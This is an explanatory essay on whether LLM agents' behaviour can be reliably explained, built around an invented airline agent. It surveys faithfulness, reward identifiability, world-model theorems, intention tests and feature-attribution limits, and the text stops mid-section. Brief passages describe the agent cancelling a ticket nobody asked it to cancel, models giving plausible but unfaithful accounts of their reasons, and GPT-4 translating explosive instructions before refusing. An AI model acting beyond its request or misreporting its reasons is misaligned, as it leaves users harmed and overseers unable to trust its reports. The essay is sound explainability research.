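# Can an artificial agent's behaviour always be reliably explained? The limits of explainability for agents built on large language models

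## The question and what counts as a reliable explanation

An artificial agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a self-driving car, a trading program or a customer-service assistant. When an agent does something unexpected, people ask why, and explainable agency, a subfield of explainable artificial intelligence, tries to answer them. Early work in the field could draw on agents whose rules a programmer had written down. Many newer agents leave the choice of action to a large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learnt from a vast body of text to predict how a text continues, and nobody wrote the rules by which it chooses. An LLM can also produce fluent explanations of its choices when asked, but these may be wrong. Whether a reliable explanation is always possible is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on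 what "reliable" and "always" mean.

### An airline agent cancels a booking

In an invented case, a passenger asks an airline's chat service, which is run by an LLM agent, to move her return flight from Sunday to Monday. The agent looks up her booking, reads the fare rules and cancels the booking. It then finds that a new ticket for Monday costs three times what she paid, and it books nothing. The passenger asks why the airline cancelled her trip. The airline's engineer asks why the agent used the cancellation function when a function for changing dates was available. A regulator asks why the system could cancel a ticket that nobody had asked it to cancel, and the law may require the airline to answer.

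Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, describe an AI agent as a program that uses an LLM as its reasoning engine and is not itself an LLM. The code around the model, or scaffold, supplies the prompts, memory and tools and carries out the actions. In the airline's case a run goes like this:

1. The scaffold puts together a prompt, a long text that holds the airline's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier conversations and the passenger's message.
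2. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Ordinary code picks a token, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text and runs the model again.
3. The text that builds up often begins with written reasoning, the chain of thought: "The change fee is high, so I will cancel and rebook." Then comes a tool call, a line in a fixed format that names a function and its inputs.
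4. The scaffold reads the tool call, checks that the agent has permission and runs the function. Only now does the booking disappear from the airline's database.
5. The result goes back into the prompt as more text. The scaffold may also save a note to memory, a store from which it fetches material for later conversations.
6. The model runs on the longer text, and the next step begins. The loop ends when the model produces a message to the passenger and no further tool call.

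Programmers wrote the prompt template, the tools, the permission checks and the memory system. The model is the learnt part, and training set its billions of numerical weights. The model supplies most of the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For an LLM agent the situation is the whole text so far, so a stray sentence from much earlier can change a decision. The engineer can point to the line of code that carried out the cancellation, but not to one that determined the decision to cancel.

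Zhu and colleagues list this opacity among the main risks of deploying such systems, along with the risk that a small early error can spread through the steps that depend on it. One deployment they survey is Minerva CQ, a call-centre platform that transcribes calls live, analyses the caller's intent, retrieves documents and triggers workflows.

### Choosing among causes

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, defines an explanation of behaviour as the selection and presentation of its causal factors in answer to a why-question. She takes this view from the philosopher David Lewis (1986) and the computer scientist Tim Miller (2019), among others. Selection is needed because any event has far too many causes to list. The causes of the cancellation, for example, included the passenger's message, the fare rules, the model's weights and the data centre's electricity supply.

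In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) use the example of a drunk driver who crashes into a tree to show how people choose which cause to cite. Both the drinking and the tree caused the crash, but people more often cite the drinking. The counterfactual effect size model, the psychological theory used in the paper, explains this choice by the fact that the drinking, unlike the tree, goes with the outcome across imagined variations of the event. If the weather and type of road stay roughly the same, the car crashes whenever the driver is drunk and does not crash whenever the driver is sober. If the tree is removed but the driver is still drunk, a crash still happens.

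A why-question also contains an unstated comparison. *Why someone asked 'why'* expresses it as "E happened rather than E′ because of C rather than C′". People rarely state the alternative E′, so whoever answers must guess it. Participants in the study read short stories and judged which alternative a questioner had in mind. The best predictor of their choices was what could have happened instead, judged in hindsight.

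The passenger is asking why the agent cancelled her flight instead of moving it. The engineer is asking why it made one function call rather than another. The regulator is asking why it didn't stop and check with the passenger first. A correct answer to one of these questions may not answer the others.

In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) start from counterfactual explanation, which accounts for an outcome by what would have had to differ for it not to happen. They argue that a definition of a good explanation must also consider how far the listener already believes each fact the explanation could offer, and they use this to examine why LLM outputs are difficult to explain well. The airline case suggests one source of difficulty. The candidate facts include every sentence of a very long prompt, and the three questioners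 hold different beliefs about what is in it. The passenger knows her fare but has never heard of the agent's memory, while the engineer knows the memory system but has not looked at the fare. If Mahon and colleagues are right, no single explanation of the cancellation is best for everyone, although whether an explanation is true does not depend on the audience.

### Reliable, faithful, plausible, interpretable

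In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) judge explanations by four criteria from the philosopher Paul Grice: truth, clarity to the receiver, brevity and relevance. They concentrate on the first two, which they call reliability and interpretability. An explanation is reliable if it is factually correct, which depends only on the explainer. Its interpretability is how much of the behaviour the receiver can understand and use, so it depends on the receiver.

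LLM agents require a slightly stricter sense of reliability, in which an explanation's claims about why the agent acted must be true and someone must be able to check them. Faithfulness is a narrower concept that measures how closely the explanation matches the process that produced the behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful.

None of the three questioners in the airline case knows that the passenger had asked two weeks earlier how refunds work, and that the scaffold had saved the note "customer wants to cancel". The agent cancels when that note is in the prompt, but charges the fee and changes the date when it isn't.

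Suppose the agent tells the passenger that it cancelled because the change fee was high. This answer is clear and plausible, and the fee really is high, but the answer is unfaithful because the agent would have accepted the same fee had the note been absent. Now suppose a member of staff with no access to the logs correctly guesses that an old note misled the agent. The guess is faithful but not reliable, because nobody can check it and the passenger may find it far-fetched. Once the engineer finds the note in the log, reruns the agent without it and sees the date change go through, the same explanation becomes reliable. A fourth answer, that the agent cancelled because the model's output named the cancellation function, is true and easy to check, but it covers only the last step in the process and doesn't help anyone predict what the agent will do with the next passenger.

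Some researchers judge an explanation by whether it helps its reader predict the model's behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) adopts this "simulatability" view, on which a useful explanation helps a person or another program predict what the model will do on related inputs. Its example is a model that accurately reports refusing prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". The explanation is very useful, even though the policy is silly, because it shows where the model will refuse too much or too little. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) separate this usefulness from faithfulness. They accept that a model's rationale may not reflect its decision process, and ask whether it helps people predict the model's behaviour anyway. An unfaithful rationale could do so. If high fees and cancellations usually go together, a passenger who believes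 the false story about the fee will often predict correctly, but she will be wrong in cases where one occurs without the other.

The word "because" is also ambiguous. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) calls a factor necessary if changing it would change the output, and sufficient if keeping it while removing the other changeable information would preserve the output. The note was necessary for the cancellation, but the engineer would have to remove the rest of the passenger's details to test whether it was also sufficient. An explanation that only cites "the note" leaves unclear whether the note was necessary, sufficient or both. Even if a model gives the same convincing reason every time, that reason may not include the factors with the most influence.

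Researchers can score these properties separately. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) covers models that explain a prediction by editing the input so that the prediction should change. An explanation is faithful if the edit does change the prediction, and it agrees with people if the edit touches the same evidence that human annotators marked. Faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. That is encouraging, but a percentage cannot keep rising at that rate, and changing one prediction is simpler than explaining a dozen dependent steps.

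### Does "why" ask for the mechanism?

Some researchers deny that a model's account of itself is an explanation. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that such accounts do not accurately reflect the mechanical process behind the output, and proposes calling them "exoplanations" because they come from outside that process. He allows that they may help readers think critically, but does not think they help anyone understand the model.

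*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes the opposing case, arguing that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons at the level of content rather than a trace of internal activations. On this view, a justification is correct if it is consistent with the structure of the subject matter. The paper adds that humans are in the same position, because the process by which a person explains a decision has no access to the brain's mechanism.

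This is partly right. The fare rules settle whether cancelling was a sensible way to save the passenger money. But she asked why the agent cancelled, and consistency with the fare rules does not show that the agent's choice depended on them. People also misreport their reasons, but that is grounds for checking what people say too. Checking the story about the fee requires a test of whether the fee made the difference, not a list of activations.

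A 2026 position paper, *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, sets a similar standard for using LLMs to account for human decisions. It distinguishes between predicting a choice, producing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. Only explanation requires evidence that links the account to what produced the decision and rules out mere rationalisation. The distinction applies to agents with little change.

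A formal definition of explanation still requires choosing a standard. Gyevnár and colleagues define an explanation function E that takes a query q and a history s of events, and returns an explanation e = E(q, s). An external scoring function R rates the explanation for that query, and the best E has the highest expected score over all queries and histories. The difficult part is choosing what R rewards, which may be fidelity, human preference or usefulness for action. An R that rewards only what readers like will favour a persuasive explainer, whether or not its explanations are true.

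### The full breakdown and the simple story

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point to a conflict between reliability and interpretability. A detailed breakdown of the agent's code would be the most reliable explanation, but the most interpretable one might be a simplified description that could mislead.

The breakdown is a worse explanation for an LLM agent, because it yields readable code for the scaffold but billions of numbers for the model. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, acknowledges that people will probably not understand an agent's internal representation of the world even when it is available. A complete breakdown also involves no selection, so by the definition Montese uses, it is only raw material for an explanation.

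The conflict is real, but a simple explanation need not mislead. Every explanation leaves causes out. The sentence about the note is true even though it omits nearly everything that happened inside the network. The sentence about the fee is false, and it is no simpler than the one about the note.

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) look for the answer outside the model. In their view, a system is explainable insofar as it gives people stable ways to probe, check and repair what it does. They imagine a clinic that uses a simple score to decide which chest-pain patients to send for same-day heart review. The score adds 1 point for an abnormal heart trace (ECG), 1 for a raised level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, and half a point for age over 65, and subtracts 1 for a clear non-cardiac cause. Patients who score 2 or more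 are sent for review. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points. When the troponin result comes back raised, the score becomes 2.5, and the nurse explains the decision by the trace and the troponin. Anyone can verify her explanation, because those two factors reach the threshold without the half point for age, and removing either one would lower the total to 1.5.

The clinic then adds a chat assistant built on an LLM. A physician asks it what would happen if only the troponin result changed, and it replies that this depends on the overall picture. The example is constructed, and Pafla and colleagues limit their claim to open-ended chat systems that lack such handles. That limit matters for the airline, where part of the behaviour is as easy to inspect as the score. The regulator asked why the system could cancel a ticket without the passenger's request. The scaffold, which is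 ordinary code, contained no step that required her confirmation. This answer is complete and checkable, and it does not involve the LLM.

### Where the question comes from

Montese asked whether an artificial agent's behaviour can always be reliably explained at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems held in Cyprus in May. Her example is a self-driving car that brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in, although it could have slowed smoothly or kept its speed. Explainable agency tries to explain such behaviour in terms of the agent's purposes, at levels ranging from a single action to the designer's intentions. This was easier for earlier agents with a belief-desire-intention architecture, because programmers wrote explicit beliefs, goals and plans into them, and explanations followed almost directly from those rules. Learnt policies lack such explicit rules,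 and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues already remark that explaining opaque models sometimes becomes unachievable.

Montese ends her three-page doctoral abstract with two questions for future work: how LLM components affect the reliability of explanations, and whether an artificial agent's behaviour can always be reliably explained. In her view, LLMs learn to predict the next token and do not learn the meaning of language, which weakens the causal links between input and output that an explanation in terms of purposes needs. This is a reason to investigate but little more, because a network's output depends causally on its input whatever the network learnt to do. The harder question is whether anyone can describe that dependence in terms of purposes.

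### Four readings of "always possible"

The weakest reading is that every action has some true causal account. This is hard to deny for software, because the scaffold is code, the network computes a mathematical function of its input, and a computer can store the random draws. But if the network gave cancelling and changing similar odds, the explanation of why the agent did one rather than the other may end with a random draw.

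Claiming that someone can find a true account of the agent's behaviour is a stronger claim than saying that one exists. The passenger sees only the chat. The engineer has logs, but may not have the weights if the airline rents its model from another company. The regulator has only what the airline hands over. The available evidence may fit several explanations equally well, which researchers call a failure of identifiability. As of early 2024, *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* described recognising an opaque agent's intentions from observation alone as an unsolved problem, and left open whether a solution was feasible. A proof that no solution is feasible would not show that there is no true account, and it would have little bearing on an engineer who can also run experiments.

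A reliable explanation must also be one that a person can understand. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the scale of these models makes it infeasible for a human to inspect or even comprehend their individual units. A person can therefore understand an agent's action only if there is a shorter description of it that is still true. There was one for the cancellation, because a single note made the difference, but other actions may not have such a simple cause.

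The most demanding reading is that people can have such an explanation for every action at acceptable cost. An airline's agent might take a dozen steps in each of several thousand conversations a day. A team may well be able to explain one cancellation in a week, but no airline will pay for that every time. Rerunning the agent also adds computing costs, since producing even a single token from an LLM is often costly and a rerun produces many. The airline also cannot know in advance which conversation the regulator will ask about, so it has to keep the prompts, notes and results of all of them.

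## Proofs about inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour

An observer who had watched an agent in every situation it could meet would know its whole policy and could predict everything it does, but might still not know what it was trying to achieve. This is a problem for telic explanations, which explain an action by the goal it serves, such as "the agent cancelled the booking to save the passenger money". Several theorems show how much about an agent's goals remains uncertain when behaviour is the only evidence, and others show which extra assumptions would reduce that uncertainty.

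### Many rewards fit one policy

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and training searches for a policy that collects a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that the behaviour serves. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) stated the problem for agents that act optimally and characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. A reward would make an attractive explanation because it is usually much shorter than the policy. For example, "get home quickly without crashing" summarises thousands of turns of a steering wheel and also predicts what the driver will do on an unfamiliar road.

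Many rewards fit any one policy. The simplest example, from The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy earns zero under it, so every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats every alternative by a margin. That excludes the zero reward, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records an objection from 2010 that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, so there is no reason to expect them to outperform every alternative by a fixed amount. A rule for picking one reward from the set also provides no evidence that the agent has that reward.

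Later methods often assume that the agent picks better actions more often without always picking the best, so the odds between two actions carry information about how much better one of them is. Even this leaves the reward open. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem on which the policy stays the same when the reward r(s, a) for action a in situation s becomes

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β·E[Φ(s′)],

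where s′ is the next situation, E is the average over what that may be, β is the discount on future rewards, and Φ is any bounded function of the situation. The change raises the long-run value of every action in a situation by the same amount, so it never affects which action looks better. For the airline agent, let Φ be 1 while a booking is open and 0 otherwise. The new reward deducts β for the step that opens the booking and pays 1 for the step that closes it straight afterwards. After discounting, the two cancel out. The agent behaves as before, although the two rewards disagree about whether opening a booking is worth anything in itself. More data would not settle the matter, because both rewards predict the same data.

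*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of the observed policy is itself a reward that reproduces the policy. If the airline agent cancels in 80% of conversations of some type and changes the date in 20%, a reward of −0.22 for cancelling and −1.61 for changing the date fits its behaviour perfectly. Of all the rewards that fit, this one is especially unhelpful because it explains the agent's behaviour only by saying that the agent values doing what it usually does.

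*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2026 condition under which an observer can identify an agent's reward exactly: the observer must already know some policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation. For example, it would be enough to know that doing nothing always has a reward of zero, but the observer cannot learn this by watching the agent.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

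These results assume that the agent chooses in a particular way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption because people make systematic mistakes. They model a person as a pair consisting of a reward R and a planner p that turns a reward into a policy. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner makes the pair fit, because a planner may ignore the reward and always output π. Although the paper is about humans, this proof applies equally to other agents.

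For example, a robot is on a strip of three squares with a charger at one end or the other. At each step, the robot can move one square or stay where it is. The observer tries every starting square with both positions of the charger. The robot always heads straight for the charger and stays there. From the far end, it moves twice and then stays put for two steps. All four pairs below produce exactly this behaviour.

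| Reading of the robot | Reward for each step | What the planner picks | Total over the four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the charger and plans well | +1 if the step ends at the charger | the highest total | 3, the best possible |
| Avoids the charger and plans badly | −1 if the step ends at the charger | the lowest total | −3, the worst possible |
| Cares only about making these moves | +1 for the move the observer recorded, otherwise 0 | the highest immediate reward | 4, the best possible |
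| Has no preferences | 0 always | the recorded move, whatever the reward | 0, like any other behaviour |

Moving the charger again would not help the observer choose between the two interpretations, because the observer has already tried every arrangement. But the interpretations predict different behaviour if an engineer replaces the robot's planner with a perfect one. A robot that wants to reach the charger would carry on as before, while one that wants to avoid it would move away. Anyone who wants to repair or assist an agent therefore needs to know more than its policy.

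Preferring the simplest reading does not identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy for any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The readings in the last two rows are close to this minimum because they need only the policy and a line or two of extra code. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise instead of maximise also adds very little code. The reading in which the robot tries to avoid the charger and does so badly is therefore about as simple as the one in which it seeks the charger well. The paper's appendix argues that counting running time as well as length does not solve the problem.

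The result depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and someone could contrive a language in which the correct reading is the shortest. "About as simple" also allows for a small difference, though a few extra symbols are weak grounds for deciding what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible reading of a human being is more complex than the empty ones. They argue that a sensible reading would have to specify each bias precisely, including why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim is false of the robot, since "go to the charger" is as short as anything in the table. It seems more likely to hold for an LLM agent, whose lapses are many and irregular.

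People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. Such assumptions are easy to find for animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about most animals' motives, so an observer can assume a motive and infer what the animal believes. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and an observer has to infer both from the model's actions.

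*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports an experiment in which inference from agents' behaviour in a navigation task was nearly perfect for their motivations but less than 50% accurate for their belief systems. The success with motivations does not contradict the proofs, because measuring accuracy requires labels that the experimenters already know, and choosing among known labels is far easier than choosing among all possible rewards. According to the paper, a lone agent in this task could behave neutrally for ever, which hid its beliefs, and questioning agents or making them compete might reveal more.

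### Recovering a model of the world

Beliefs seem easier to infer if the observer already knows the agent's goals. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from the environment and the policy, whereas Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, recover the environment from the goal and the policy. They prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learnt a world model, which they define as an approximation of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

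The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the state fully and acts without randomness. It accepts goals made of subgoals in sequence, such as "reach the desk, then press the button", and choices between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

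The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices in a series of dilemmas. Suppose an action succeeds with unknown probability, and the agent's goal is to try it 20 times after committing, with its first move, to one of two results. It goes left for "at most k successes" or right for "more than k". A competent agent goes right when k is low and left when k is high. The k at which it switches shows how many successes its policy implies are likely, and dividing by 20 gives an estimate of the probability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) works through an example with a true probability of 0.35 and δ = 0.2. The last k at which the agent favours "more than k" must be 5, 6 or 7, so the estimate falls between 0.25 and 0.35.

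Richens and colleagues prove that the error of their estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals of depth 101, the bound is about 7.5 percentage points when P is one half. When P is 1%, the bound is about 1.5 points, which is more than P itself, so the agent need not have learnt that the rare event can happen at all. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learnt anything about the probabilities, and a second theorem shows that no procedure could recover them from its policy.

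Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not meet the competence assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the proof guaranteed nothing about what could be extracted from them. The extraction method still recovered the environment with low average error, and the error fell as the agents learnt to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

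Cifuentes removes two of the assumptions. His version of the theorem covers agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two options can reach a δ of one half while revealing nothing. It also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings. For these agents, the goals refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it, and its best strategy after the first move is to wander at random until it reaches the required states. Cifuentes warns that the theorem may fail if slow success counts for less. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

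Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model of the environment, but not that the agent uses this model, for example to plan. The model they recover also matches the true environment, within the error bound, rather than the agent's own view of it. To recover that view, they need the further assumption that the agent's behaviour is highly consistent with some model of its own. "The agent cancelled because it expected a cheap fare on Monday" is a claim about the agent's own view, so it depends on that assumption.

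In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model guides an agent's behaviour, and ask how far an observer can use inferred beliefs to predict what the agent will do in a new environment. They derive bounds on the agent's behaviour in unseen environments, which set a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone. An observer may therefore explain well everything an agent has done and still be unable to predict exactly what it will do after the airline changes its booking system.

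### A definition of intention that someone can test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines what it means for an agent to intend an outcome. Roughly, the agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he would not light the fire if he were sure of getting the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

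The formal version uses a causal model with variables for chance events, the agent's decision and its utility, meaning how good the result is for the agent. An agent following policy π intentionally causes a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with Y held at the values π would have produced,

and no smaller set would do. The full definition also restricts Y to the circumstances in which the agent meant to bring it about, so that a lucky accident does not count as intended. If the airline agent cancelled to spare the passenger the change fee, then changing the date would have been at least as good once the airline had guaranteed to waive the fee.

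Applying this definition requires knowing the agent's utility and its beliefs about the world, which an observer does not. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition, which tests whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is fixed. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent maximises expected utility under every possible intervention and departs from its alternative policy only for a strict gain. These conditions in effect fix the planner in advance, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not apply. Under the behavioural definition, the robot on the strip intends to reach the charger. A robot that hated the charger and planned badly would be classified the same way, because Ward and colleagues' proof relies on the assumption that no such robot exists.

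The test is still useful. In CoinRun, a video game where the goal is to collect a coin, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it, so it passes the test for intending to get the coin.

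Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When instructed to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user said the word, and kept going when the user said "apple" instead. Another result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues give two other explanations, both consistent with GPT-4's replies. Its beliefs may have changed, because it recognised what the instructions were for only when the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised this all along, and the name made it put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful, which would be a change in its priorities.

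### Does a goal have to be a real inner cause?

How serious these ambiguities are depends on what a goal is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so predicts its behaviour well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Dennett applied this stance to people, animals and machines, and that taking it does not require any view of what the system is really like inside. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) contrasts this with the intentional realism of Jerry Fodor, for whom beliefs and desires are real internal representations that causally guide action. The paper argues that because LLMs learn to imitate human text, apparent goal pursuit in their output is weak evidence of a goal, and researchers should look for a matching state in the model's computations.

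Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem has much less force for a follower of Dennett. If two readings predict the same action in every situation, it is hard to see what would make one of them false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* similarly allows that there may be no ground truth about which of several near-identical beliefs a system has. The observer can choose the most convenient reading, and "seeks the charger" is easier to use than its double negative. But the two readings differ about what would happen if an engineer improved the planner, so even someone who cares only about prediction has reason not to choose on convenience alone.

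On Fodor's view there is a fact about which reading is correct, and the theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, whose decision to call a bet is consistent with two explanations. She may want to win the money and judge from her cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and judge from his confident play that he holds the better hand. Reading the procedure in her head might show whether she weighed the cards or his manner, provided that its parts mean what they appear to mean. A world model extracted from a policy is also incomplete evidence for a realist, since Richens and colleagues do not show that the agent uses it.

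A reliable explanation must make claims that are true and checkable, which is more than a convenient description requires but less than Fodor's view does. An explanation that cites a goal should at least predict the agent's behaviour correctly when the situation is changed so that rival explanations predict something different. If no such change exists, an honest explainer can report the behaviour without saying which goal the agent has.

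### What the theorems imply for LLM agents

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to LLM agents because it requires only a policy. Their framework can treat the whole conversation so far as the current state, and it allows for choices that look random. But the theorem does not imply that LLM agents have no goals, or that nobody can discover them. The airline's engineer has evidence besides behaviour, including the standing instructions, any training records the model's supplier will share, and perhaps the network itself, although inferring internal mechanisms has its own identifiability problems.

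The theorem also doesn't apply to explanations that cite no goal, such as the one that traces the cancellation to the old note. The note's effect is a fact about the policy, so it is the same for every pair of planner and reward that fits the policy. The engineer can therefore tell the passenger that the agent cancelled because of the note, without knowing what the agent wanted, if it wanted anything.

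The positive results are harder to apply to LLM agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the environments of LLM agents, cites a 2025 proof of this type as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models. That is a fair summary, but the proof requires competence at every goal in a demanding set, and an LLM agent may complete a long series of bookings and then get a simple date wrong. If an agent always fails at even one of the goals, the theorem guarantees nothing about it. The theorem also assumes fixed rules, whereas fares change from day to day. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) rates the causal models of current LLM agents as largely absent, which doesn't contradict the theorem because it doesn't cover agents that fall short of its conditions. Such an agent may still have learnt a good model but plan badly, as Richens and colleagues note.

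Uneven competence also weakens the test for intention. Ward and colleagues' definition assumes that an agent adapts optimally. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough for the definition to apply, but admit that it is unclear how far language models meet the assumption. Suppose the airline waives the change fee and the agent cancels anyway. The fee may never have been its reason, or the agent may have overlooked the waiver in a long prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies an LLM agent that navigates a grid, where consistent failure may likewise reflect a lack of ability rather than of a goal. The researchers therefore test the agent's basic abilities before altering its surroundings, and examine its internal representations as well as its moves. The airline's engineer could begin by asking the agent, with the same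 prompt, how much the change would cost. An answer that still included the fee would suggest the agent had missed the waiver.

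## Proofs about explaining a trained model

If the airline runs the model on its own machines, its engineer can study more than the agent's behaviour. She has the weights and can compute any quantity inside the network for any prompt, whereas someone who only watches an agent cannot tell which of many rewards it serves. There are still theorems about what the engineer can and cannot explain, and most of them depend on how short the explanation has to be and what form it takes.

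### The complete trace

The optimistic argument is that a computer can record every step of an LLM agent's run, from the prompt through every number in the network and every random draw to the cancellation. Each step follows from earlier ones by a rule of arithmetic or a line of code, so the record is a complete causal account of the cancellation. A similar account exists for anything else the agent does.

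This argument shows that a true account always exists, and none of the theorems below contradicts it. But the account is too long for a person to check step by step. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for every token. If the agent produced 500 tokens of reasoning and tool calls, it performed about 70 trillion operations, not counting those needed to read the prompt. An engineer who checked one operation per second would need more than two million years.

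The trace also does not show which input was the reason for the agent's action. The old note about cancelling and the passenger's seat preference pass through the same multiplications. To tell whether the note was the reason, the engineer has to know what the agent would have done without it, and the trace of a single run does not contain that information.

She needs something shorter. She might score each part of the prompt by its influence, replace the network with a simpler rule, or describe the part of the network that produced the behaviour.

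### Scoring the inputs

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Two widely used methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, compare the actual input with a baseline, such as an average case or an input with every value set to zero. SHAP's formula comes from game theory. It switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages these changes over all possible orders. Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values and adds up how steeply the output responds to each input along the way.

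Both methods are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. Both are also linear, meaning that if a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

Completeness sounds like a safeguard, but when there is only one input it fixes the score entirely. Suppose a model computes how strongly it favours cancelling a booking, and its only input is the change fee x, in hundreds of dollars. The baseline is no fee. Here are two such models:

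| Model | Output with no fee | Output at $100 | Attribution to the fee | Output at $110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

The second function has a slope of 3 − 4x, so it peaks at 1.125 when the fee is $75 and is falling at $100. A passenger who learns only that the fee has an attribution of 1 cannot tell whether a higher fee would have made the model more or less likely to cancel. Two models can also respond identically to fees around $100 but have different attributions. For example, a third model could match the first at every fee above $90 but start from 1 instead of 0 when there is no fee. Its attribution would be 0, while the first model's is 1.

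Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that every complete and linear method has this problem when the model comes from a moderately rich family, as ordinary neural networks do. They treat the person reading the attribution as someone testing one hypothesis about the model's behaviour near the actual input against another, for example "rising" against "falling". Specificity is the probability that the reader accepts "rising" when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the reader rejects it when "falling" is true, each measured on the least favourable model. The theorem is that

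specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and a reader can do that well by tossing a coin and ignoring the attribution. The proof fixes any behaviour near the actual input and then bends the function further away until the attribution takes whatever value is wanted. There is room to do this because at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

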